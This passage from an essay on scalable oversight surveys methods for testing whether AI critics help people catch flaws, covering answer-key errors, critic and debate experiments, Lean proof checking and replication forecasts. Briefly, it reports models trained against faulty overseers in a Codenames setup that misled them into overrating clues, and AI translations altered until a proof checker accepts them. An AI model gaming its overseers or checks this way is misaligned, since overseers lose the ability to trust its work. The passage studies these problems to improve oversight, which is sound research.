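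Other errors are planted. In the science collection, GPT-4 drafted false solutions to graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts, most of them with PhDs, edited or rewrote 165 of the 198 drafts. They were told to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had time to search the internet. An expert can therefore plant flaws that a non-expert would struggle to find. To learn whether non-experts could confirm these flaws, researchers would have to show them both true and false explanations of the errors and test whether they could tell them apart.

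Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on the collections. They asked each model whether a piece of reasoning was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it. Another model compared each explanation with the expert's.

| Share of flaws explained correctly | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
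| Legal arguments, by sentence | 82% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban arguments, by sentence | 87% | 87% |

Some models could detect flawed solutions but not identify the errors in them. On the science questions, GPT-4o separated sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4, but was worse at identifying the error.

The hardest errors were in arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program worked, but for the wrong reasons. The best model explained 40% of these errors correctly, and the human experts explained 26%. Reviewers found problems in about half of the arguments with correct verdicts (323 of 648). A study that scored only verdicts would have counted all 648 as successes.

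### Errors in the answer key

Experts make mistakes too, and the medical collection shows how hard these are to identify. The clinicians agreed with the exam's answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. The question may have been hard, the key may have been wrong, or the clinicians, most of whom worked in the UK, may have followed different standards from those of the American exam. Recchia and colleagues marked these 97 questions as unreliable and excluded them from their main results.

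Some of the disagreement may also come from experts deferring to the model. For the last 170 questions, the clinicians knew that the model did badly on questions of this type. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model on 69% of the earlier questions and 58% of these, while that clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' answers did not change noticeably.

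Selecting questions that models get wrong raises the share with errors in the answer key, just as filtering planted flaws for difficulty can raise the share of harmless edits. Suppose a test's key is wrong on 5% of the questions, and researchers keep only the questions on which it disagrees with a model that is right 90% of the time. The key will be wrong on about a third of the remaining questions. If the model is right 99% of the time, the key will be wrong on more than four-fifths of them.

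This is a particular risk for Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions, because its makers kept questions that leading models had failed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review every question and its official answer, with models' answers as additional evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired another 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam.

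Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. Part of this rise could be circular, because reviewers used models' answers when deciding which questions to accept and how to repair the others. Experts made the final decisions, but a model's answer can sway them.

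The 689 unsettled questions are not necessarily wrong. For some, the experts disagreed or would have needed specialist knowledge they lacked. These questions were above the verification ceiling of this group of reviewers, though another specialist might settle them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Refining an exam makes its answer key more reliable but also tends to remove the questions that experts find hardest to confirm.

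In a critique study, an error in the key makes a correct criticism count as a false alarm. Researchers can reduce this problem by sending disagreements between a critic and the key to a new expert, who should not know which judgment came from the critic. They should also check a sample of cases where the critic and the key agree, because if they review only disagreements, every correction to the key will favour the critic.

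### When experts disagree

Some work has no answer key, only experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with four researchers rating each proposal. The raters first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

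Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by using only the scores that researchers gave after discussion and were strongly confident in. For the final test, they also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

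Discussion alone did little to improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards when Baig and colleagues included scores of every confidence level. Most of the improvement came from choosing judgements that researchers were likely to agree on, so the test covers only the clearer cases.

The discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Pointing out such mistakes can correct them. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Pointing out a mistake will not settle these disagreements, although an experiment might settle some of the factual ones.

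How well could a perfect judge do on such a test? Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement rate of 77% then implies that *p* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time, and a model that scored much higher would be reproducing the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree 77% of the time even if their labels were much less accurate.

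### Fewer tasks with better experts

Leike expects researchers to run out of experts who can judge the work better than the model. The results of *FindTheFlaws* suggest that this had already begun with models from 2025. The best model correctly explained far more of the medical errors than the clinician did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinician, who worked alone and had to match a reference based on several clinicians' opinions. A panel might have done better, as one did in surgery, where the human score came from the majority vote of three clinicians. Models have since improved a good deal, so researchers planning a sandwiching study now should first test whether their experts still outperform the model.

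Human researchers still did better than the models in *TASTE*. But the reference there is the researchers' own opinion, so the test would not reveal a model with better judgement than theirs. Such a model would lose a point each time it correctly disagreed with them.

### Making the overseer weaker

If experts no longer outperform the best models, researchers can run the comparison with weaker models. A weak model takes the non-expert's role, a stronger one is the model under oversight, and human experts or the best available model provide the reference. Recchia and colleagues suggest using their collections this way. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model they tested on several of them, could act as the judge.

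Another way to do this is to have a capable model pretend to be less capable. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a system that asks users simple questions about the website they want, then writes a specification. In the main experiment, one model played the non-expert user and another checked the specification against a hidden list of requirements. Specifications written by GPT-5 met 67% of the requirements with this system and 50% after an ordinary conversation. A model playing a non-expert still has technical knowledge and may give more useful answers than a real user would, so the researchers also compared the simulated users with real ones.

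Researchers have the most control when they program the overseer's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* does this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A model gives a one-word clue that should lead a fixed guessing program to six good words and away from four bad ones. The score is the number of good words the program picks before picking a bad one. A flawless overseer can calculate the score exactly, so it serves as the reference.

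The researchers trained models with several faulty overseers, including these two:

- The negligent overseer never looks at two of the four bad words.
- The biased overseer looks at all four but underestimates how closely two of them match the clue.

Without help, both overseers were badly misled. The negligent one believed that clues scored 4.2 on average when they really scored 2.8, and the biased one believed they averaged 4.3 when they really averaged 2.7.

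The researchers then added a critic that warned of specific bad words, so the overseer only had to judge whether the warnings were valid. With this critic, the negligent overseer and a flawless overseer were both right 91% of the time. The biased overseer was right only 72% of the time, because it still underestimated the danger of words the critic pointed out.

The critic helped the overseer find flaws but not confirm them. If researchers handicap an overseer by limiting its reading time or hiding part of the document, a critic can supply what the overseer missed, and oversight will probably look successful. A harder test would use an overseer that still misunderstands the subject after hearing the explanation.

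All of these substitutes assume that the overseer's weakness resembles the weakness people will have when they oversee more capable models. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* recommends that anyone who makes this assumption explain how the method compensates for the weakness and why the same mechanism would work on the real task. The Codenames result is evidence about overseers who overlook things, but it gives no reason to expect that a critic will help people who cannot follow the critic's argument.

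### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can judge the work, but several specialists can each judge part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements. In its example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient's disease but can rule out a heart problem.

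Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and a specialist rules out one wrong answer at random. A correct model never chooses the answer that the specialist ruled out. A mistaken model chooses it once in every *K* − 1 mistakes, on average. If *h* is the share of questions on which the model chooses the ruled-out answer, its accuracy *A* is therefore

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*h*

For example, if the model chooses the ruled-out answer on 10 of 100 questions with five options each, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 60%. We can calculate this without knowing the correct answer to any question.

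With partial answers, researchers need (*K* − 2 + *A*)/*A* times as many questions to estimate accuracy as precisely as they could with full answers, which is six times as many in this example. The paper also gives ways to combine a few full answers with many partial ones.

The method assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Researchers can help make this true by choosing at random which specialist to ask about each question. The assumption still fails if specialists cannot rule out the most tempting wrong answers. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of questions, each time choosing a rare disease that no specialist can rule out. The model then never chooses a ruled-out answer, so its estimated accuracy is 100%.

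Partitioned supervision can let a group verify answers that no single member could, but some specialist must still be able to make each judgement. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which most critique studies do not have. A team of specialists could adapt the idea by dividing up a critic's claims, so that a statistician checks the claim about sample size and a chemist checks the claim about a reaction. However, both could miss a flaw that only someone with both kinds of knowledge would recognise.

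## Using tests, simulators and proof checkers as the reference

Somebody has to understand each judgement that goes into an expert reference, however the experts divide the work. Sometimes a machine can supply the reference instead. A program that gives the wrong output on a test has a flaw, even if nobody knows where it is. People only have to agree on what the program should do.

### How the design works

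The design has four steps:

1. Researchers collect work that a machine can check, such as a model's attempts at a programming problem.
2. They run the check and record which attempts pass and which fail.
3. They ask evaluators to judge the work without the results or any means of running the check. Some of the evaluators also see comments from a critic, which has no access to the results either.
4. They compare how often evaluators are right with and without the comments.

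The specification describes what the work has to do. For a program that sorts numbers, it might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Someone who cannot read the program can still accept this specification and check whether a particular output meets it.

Unlike a planted flaw, a flaw that makes a test fail can enter the reference even if nobody can explain it, and it can be a model's own mistake. But this design still doesn't measure how often critics catch flaws that nobody can confirm, because anyone with the test could watch the program fail. Researchers lower the evaluators' verification ceiling by withholding the test, then measure how well the evaluators do without it. To apply the result to work that never had a test, researchers must assume that critics and evaluators would do about as well there.

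### CriticGPT on competition problems

McAleese and colleagues used this design in the CriticGPT experiment that Leike described. They used problems like those in Code Contests, DeepMind's collection of competition programming problems, which come with tests. ChatGPT attempted hard problems many times, until the researchers had pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. A critic wrote one critique of each program. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which program in each pair was correct and could not run either.

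The critiques made no significant difference, and the contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'".

Such an experiment could easily miss a useful benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,470 judgements with critiques and the same number without. If each judgement takes the full 20 minutes, that is 980 hours of work.

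Still, CriticGPT had looked much better on planted bugs. Leike regards the competition problems as the real test, because CriticGPT had trained on the same kind of planted bugs it was evaluated on. The researchers also measured success differently, counting how often a critique named the planted bug, whereas here a critique had to lead a contractor to the right program. And the critic here was an early version without the search procedure.

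McAleese and colleagues suspect that the main cause was an imbalance in computing power. Contractors could tell the two programs apart without help on easier problems, so the researchers needed problems that ChatGPT rarely solved. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in 200 attempts, producing a correct program takes about 200 attempts, while the critic gets only one attempt to find the flaw in a faulty program. The critics could not spot the bugs in these programs, and the researchers did little to test whether a critic with more computing power would have found them.

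Later work at OpenAI suggests that finding a bug can take little compute. Trębacz and colleagues gave their code reviewer a small fraction of the compute used to write the code, and it still caught a large share of the known serious problems. When they cut its compute, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. But the known problems were ones that an earlier reviewer had found, so they don't include the bugs that take the most compute to find.

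### Stronger critics and weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the best recent experiment of this kind, replaces the contractors with models. A strong model answered a question and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 competition programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Withheld tests determined whether a program was correct, and a hidden solution grid determined whether a puzzle answer was correct.

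In the control condition, the judge saw the strong model's answer and arguments but had no critic. This is open consultancy, the control that Recchia and colleagues recommend for exposing deference.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Each score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Plain accuracy would overrate a judge that accepts every answer. If 74% of the answers are correct, such a judge is right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 42% because it scores zero on recognising wrong answers.

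| Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Task | Gain from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Programs | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Programs | 1.4, not significant |
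| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Programs | −0.2, not significant |

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message did not increase the gain.

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was on its own, and the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a verdict. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. These two conditions may plausibly explain the successes, but five pairs are too few to establish that.

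In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that copied all the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. The transcripts suggest that the judges did more than copy, since they did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed. To settle this, researchers could measure how often judges overrule a critic that is wrong. They would also need to repeat the experiment with people, who may check less or get tired.

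### When the tests are wrong

A program that passes its tests may still be faulty. If a bug affects 1% of possible inputs, 100 random tests will miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The problem gets worse when researchers sample many programs for each problem, as they did for CriticGPT. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the tests pass 1% of the faulty programs. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 correct programs pass, along with 99 of the 9,900 faulty ones, so about half of the programs that pass are wrong. An evaluator who compares one of these wrong programs with a failing program has no right answer to choose, however good the critique is. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a version of Code Contests with extra tests, so fewer faulty programs pass.

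A November 2026 audit, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), shows how much such errors can distort a critic's score. Farrag repeated the experiment in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had found that models often reject correct code. The experiment used pairs of short programs, one labelled correct and the other buggy. In the largest set, the test files defined the checks but never ran them, so all 533 "correct" entries passed, as did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, every buggy program failed, and so did 26 of the "correct" entries.

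Farrag checked the labels against the strongest public tests, removed the programs whose labels were wrong or untestable, and had six models review the rest. When asked to explain and fix any problems, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs labeled correct. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the programs and found that 79 of those labeled correct were defective. Many failed only in unusual cases, such as integers too large for Java to store. With the labels corrected, the rate of false rejections fell to 5.9%.

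The reviewing models rejected supposedly correct programs and proposed a usable fix 406 times. Only 121 of these rejections concerned programs without a known defect. The other 70% looked like false alarms because the reference was wrong. In the main search of rejected programs, Farrag identified 39 new defective ones, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them.

The corrected figure probably makes the models look slightly better than they are. Farrag searched mainly among programs that some model had rejected, so defective programs that every model accepted are still labelled correct.

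Checks can also reject sound work, as Mahmud's simulator did with six chip designs. When the work is a short program, people can correct both kinds of mistake by reading the specification and trying an input. If nobody could follow the work, people would have to rely on the check.

### What a proof checker confirms

A proof checker can cover every case, while tests cover only some. The most widely used proof checker in recent AI mathematics is Lean, a language in which people or models write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier results and a few standard axioms.

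In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Its first version had 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. One independently written checker took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

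The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, on four grounds:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

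Only the first of these requires a person to understand any mathematics, and then only the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. People can therefore trust a result that almost nobody could confirm by reading the proof.

Several checkers are better than one because a checker can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (the security company Trail of Bits, 2026) presents a bogus proof that exploited a fault in Lean. A list of the proof's assumptions contained a warning sign, an extra axiom that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

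A misstated theorem is harder to guard against, since the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would notice this at once, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that experts would have to read first.

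Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a researcher who labelled every paper with working code as "proved" would mislabel those papers.

### Errors in published proofs

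Formalising an old proof can produce a list of natural flaws. The classification of finite simple groups, which identifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, has a proof of about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The rewrite took 24 days and is 43.1 million lines long.

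The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the 1986 proof relies on. Axiom proved the theorem another way.

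The flaw had been in print for 40 years. Experts can now confirm it by checking a counterexample, so it is below their verification ceiling, but it arose without anyone having to think of it and plant it. The project website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, has a page for errata. Researchers could give a critic the original papers and count how many of the errors listed there it finds. The critic would need to have finished training before October 2026 and have no internet access, or it might reproduce the corrections from its training data or look them up.

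The errata may be incomplete, because the agents could prove a result differently from the published proof and might then never discover an error in a step they avoided. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared another AI-written proof with its sources and found that it follows the classical strategy but that its intermediate results often differ from the published ones. None of the differences Asher examined revealed an error in either version.

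The roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the formalised classification theorem also need checking. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it.

### Testing critics on written proofs

Researchers could use Lean to label ordinary written proofs and then hide the labels. Mathematics students would read part of a proof, with or without a critique, and say whether a particular step was correct. The researchers would compare the students' answers with the labels, so no one would need to be able to judge the step by reading it.

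To get sound proofs, researchers could have a model rewrite Lean-accepted proofs in prose. Models do this more reliably than they translate prose into Lean, because a formal proof already contains every assumption, whereas a written one often leaves some for the reader to supply (*AIProver*, 2026). The prose version may still omit or distort something, so a second model should compare it with the original.

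Unsound proofs are harder to label. When Lean rejects a translated proof, the mathematics may be wrong, but *Magenta* (2026) points out that the error may instead be in the translation. A search for a formal proof can also run out of time on a true statement, so *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns against treating a missing proof as evidence that an answer is wrong. Researchers should label a step false only if Lean accepts a proof that it is false, such as a counterexample, and leave other failures unlabeled. This rule misses an important kind of flaw, a step that is true but does not follow from the reasons given, because no counterexample to such a step exists.

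The labels also have to apply to individual steps. Axiom's work proves the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so a researcher who labels whole theorems would mark the 1986 proof as correct and count a critic's discovery of its flaw as a false alarm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, describe the same danger when an AI model translates a proof into Lean, because the model can change the argument until Lean accepts it. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so it cannot be used to confirm that the written steps are correct.

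Even a label for a single step is only as reliable as the step's formal translation. *FaithSieve* (2026) requires the formal check to cover the same step as the written proof and express the same claim. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines three checks for bad translations: models compare the formal and written statements, a program tries numerical examples, and a vacuity check looks for theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, such as "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square." According to the paper, none of these checks is sufficient by itself.

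### Checking the criticism as well as the verdict

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not which criticism of it is right. One critic may blame a loop that stops too early and another a variable that overflows, and either criticism would lead an evaluator to the correct verdict that the program is wrong.

Researchers can learn more by asking the critic for a witness, in Marro and colleagues' sense. For a program, the witness could be an input on which the critic predicts the program will fail, along with the correct output. If the program gives a different output and the specification supports the critic's, the criticism itself has passed a test.

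A critic can also propose a fix. When the models in Farrag's study correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests 93% of the time, and 85% of the time on the two strongest sets of tests. Other models judged that more than 99% of the explanations identified the bug. But the programs were short and most of the bugs were simple. On a hard competition problem, a critic might understand exactly why a program fails and still be unable to write one that works. It might also discard the program and write a new one, which would not show whether its explanation was right.

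### Work without a specification

Leike most wants to use critics on AI-written alignment research, where researchers often have no correct labels to check judgements against. Programs can check parts of this research, including its code and any formal proofs. But an experiment's code can pass every test while the experiment measures the wrong thing, and no program can determine whether the results justify deploying a model.

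Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can break judgements like these into smaller claims that are easier to check, such as a hidden assumption in a proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. Their experiments did not test this idea, because they used only tasks with a mechanical check. Some of the smaller claims would be predictions about experiments, which have no reference until someone runs the experiment.

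## Waiting for later events and experiments

A critic might object that a published psychological effect is a fluke of the people who took part. Experts may be unable to confirm this by reading the paper, and no program can check it. But if other researchers repeat the study with new participants and find no effect, their result supports the objection with evidence that nobody had when the critic raised it.

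Delayed ground truth is a reference that becomes available only after the critic writes its critique, either because it did not exist before then or because it was hidden. It can include flaws that nobody understood in advance. A study can therefore include flaws that nobody could verify at the time of the critique, unlike planted flaws, which someone can always verify.

In a backward design, researchers give the critic work from before some date and score its critiques against errors people have established since. In a forward design, they store the critiques now and score them when replications, trials or other events produce results.

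### Errors that people have found since

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. They drew on WithdrarXiv, a dataset of 14,000 withdrawn preprints with the reasons for withdrawal, and on PubPeer, a website where readers challenge published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors.

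Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used WithdrarXiv alone. They began with 6,018 papers that the dataset lists as withdrawn for critical errors, but many of the withdrawal notes were too vague to serve as a reference, such as "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes". A model found only 2,190 notes that specified the error, and manual checks left 1,225 papers. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on checking whether theorems are new, found a similar problem among 26 mathematics papers whose authors had withdrawn them because the result was already known. In 14 cases, the note did not identify the earlier work.

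Zhang and Abernethy let each model name up to five problems per paper. On 245 test papers, o3 named the author's stated problem 48% of the time when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source file. A claim counted only if both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself judged that it matched the author's note. When a note is vague, the score depends heavily on who does the matching. With Gemini as the only judge, o3's score on the PDFs would have been 80%. In one case, a critic had objected to an unnumbered equation and the author's note cited equation 13, and Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

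o3's scores in the two studies differ partly because the studies have different mixes of errors. SPOT includes 27 duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of them in four attempts, although it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs. Most of the papers in Zhang and Abernethy's study are in mathematics and physics.

The two studies also treat claims of unlisted errors differently. Son and colleagues counted any claim that matched no listed error as a false alarm, which gave o3 a precision of 6%. Zhang and Abernethy had their two judges check each claim against the paper, which gave 30%. As Xi and colleagues point out, many withdrawn preprints never went through peer review, so they may contain errors besides the one in the withdrawal note. Son and colleagues considered unlisted errors highly unlikely after experts had examined the models' comments on a few papers, but the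 experts did find a probable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged that a paper gave a material's surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, which makes it 10,000 times too small.

Neither study makes full use of the delay. Son and colleagues removed errors that readers could detect only with outside data or code. Zhang and Abernethy removed bugs in code, unreliable raw data and problems "revealed by new observations". These exclusions are fair to the critics, who saw only the paper. But the remaining errors are natural flaws that somebody found by reading and could explain, so humans could probably have verified most of them from the start. A backward-looking study could test harder flaws by keeping the excluded papers and asking the critic how likely each main conclusion is to be wrong.

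### Altering what an experiment found

Researchers can also use an experiment's result to plant a flaw that nobody could recognise by reasoning alone. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* for a test called BrainBench. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by exchanging the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They kept the background and methods the same and had to make the new version coherent, so it was wrong only because the experiment had come out differently.

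Like other researchers who plant flaws, the neuroscientists had the original, but it contained a result that people had to run an experiment to learn.

Models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 people with expertise in neuroscience. Counting just the fifth of human answers given with the most relevant expertise raised the human figure only to 66%. Models can therefore detect some wrong results that most experts cannot.

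Luo and colleagues also compared which abstracts people and models found hard. The correlation between a model and the human experts was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.75 between two models. This suggests that human difficulty is a poor guide to a model's difficulty, so a critic may not do worse on flaws that experts cannot confirm. However, human answers are noisy, which would make the first correlation look weaker than it is.

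BrainBench is not yet a test of oversight. The models chose between two versions without giving reasons, and the researchers counted the version whose wording was more predictable to the model as its choice. These choices were also scored against the published result, which may itself be a fluke.

### Sealing critiques until the results arrive

In a forward design, researchers collect the critiques and fix the scoring rules before anyone has the results. They can then publish a hash of the critique file, a short code that would no longer match if someone edited the critiques. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of training other models, used hashes to freeze its three main sets of 150 training runs before it evaluated any model.

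Replications are a good source of results because researchers already run them in large numbers. The biggest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The new studies found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55%). The rate was 49% when counted by paper.

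That rate depends on what counts as success. The researchers applied thirteen criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. Anyone who scores a critic against replications should therefore choose the criterion before the results come in, so that they can't pick the one that makes the critic look best.

SCORE also had people and machines forecast the results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. None of the three automated systems was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest.

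Newer systems have done better in a public contest that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate, and the Center calculated their Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a team that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table combines results from the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* with the number of teams in each round.

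| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the top-rated fifth of claims minus that of the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science thinks some teams may have done worse in the third round because they expected replication rates like those of the earlier rounds, 52% and 55%, when the actual rate was 46%. The third round also drew on a different replication project, about health behaviour, and had few claims. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says models need to score consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction is a workable way to evaluate research.

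These systems submitted only a number. To test a critic, researchers would also ask for a criticism and have experts examine it before the results arrive.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers are about to replicate 400 findings. A critic reads the original papers and flags 200 of the findings as unlikely to hold up, giving a reason for each. The researchers seal the flags and then run the replications.

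| | Failed to replicate | Replicated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 240 | 400 |

The critic's precision is 60% (120 of 200), and its recall, the share of failures that it flagged, is 75% (120 of 160). Flagging 200 findings at random would give a precision of about 40% and a recall of about 50%. The critic evidently has some skill, but that skill may consist entirely of detecting problems that experts could confirm.

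To find out, the researchers ask experts to examine the 200 reasons before any results are known. In a fixed amount of time, the experts mark each reason as confirmed, rejected or impossible for them to confirm. They put 80 in the last group. When the results arrive, 44 of those 80 findings (55%) have failed.

This group, which would be empty in a planted-flaw study, has 80 members here, and their failure rate is direct evidence about claims that the experts could not judge. The experts have to mark the reasons before the outcomes are known because a criticism looks much easier to confirm once the finding has failed.

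The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 80) = 0.109

or about 11 points. The true failure rate for such claims is therefore plausibly anywhere from 44% to 66%. The base rate, the share of all 400 findings that failed, is 40%, just below this range. So the claims that experts could not confirm probably do contain information, though perhaps not much.

Of the 80 findings the critic flagged, 44 failed, but not all 44 can be credited to the critic. About 32 would have failed if it had chosen 80 findings at random, so it picked out only about 12 more failures than chance would have. The study also does not give *w*, the critic's catch rate on flaws that nobody can confirm. Calculating *w* would require knowing how many of the 160 failures were due to such flaws, including failures that the critic never flagged.

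The base rate is also an easy standard to beat. The critic may have flagged surprising results from small samples, which many people would doubt without reading a critique. The researchers should have the experts forecast every replication before seeing the critic's reasons. If the experts already gave these 80 findings a 55% chance of failing, the critic added nothing. SCORE's human forecasters were right more than three-quarters of the time, so expert forecasts can be a harder standard to beat.

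A study needs many unconfirmable claims to give a firm result. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a 40% base rate at the 5% significance level. The last column assumes, as in the example, that one finding in five leads to such a claim.

| True failure rate of findings with unconfirmable claims | Claims needed | Findings to replicate |
|---|---|---|
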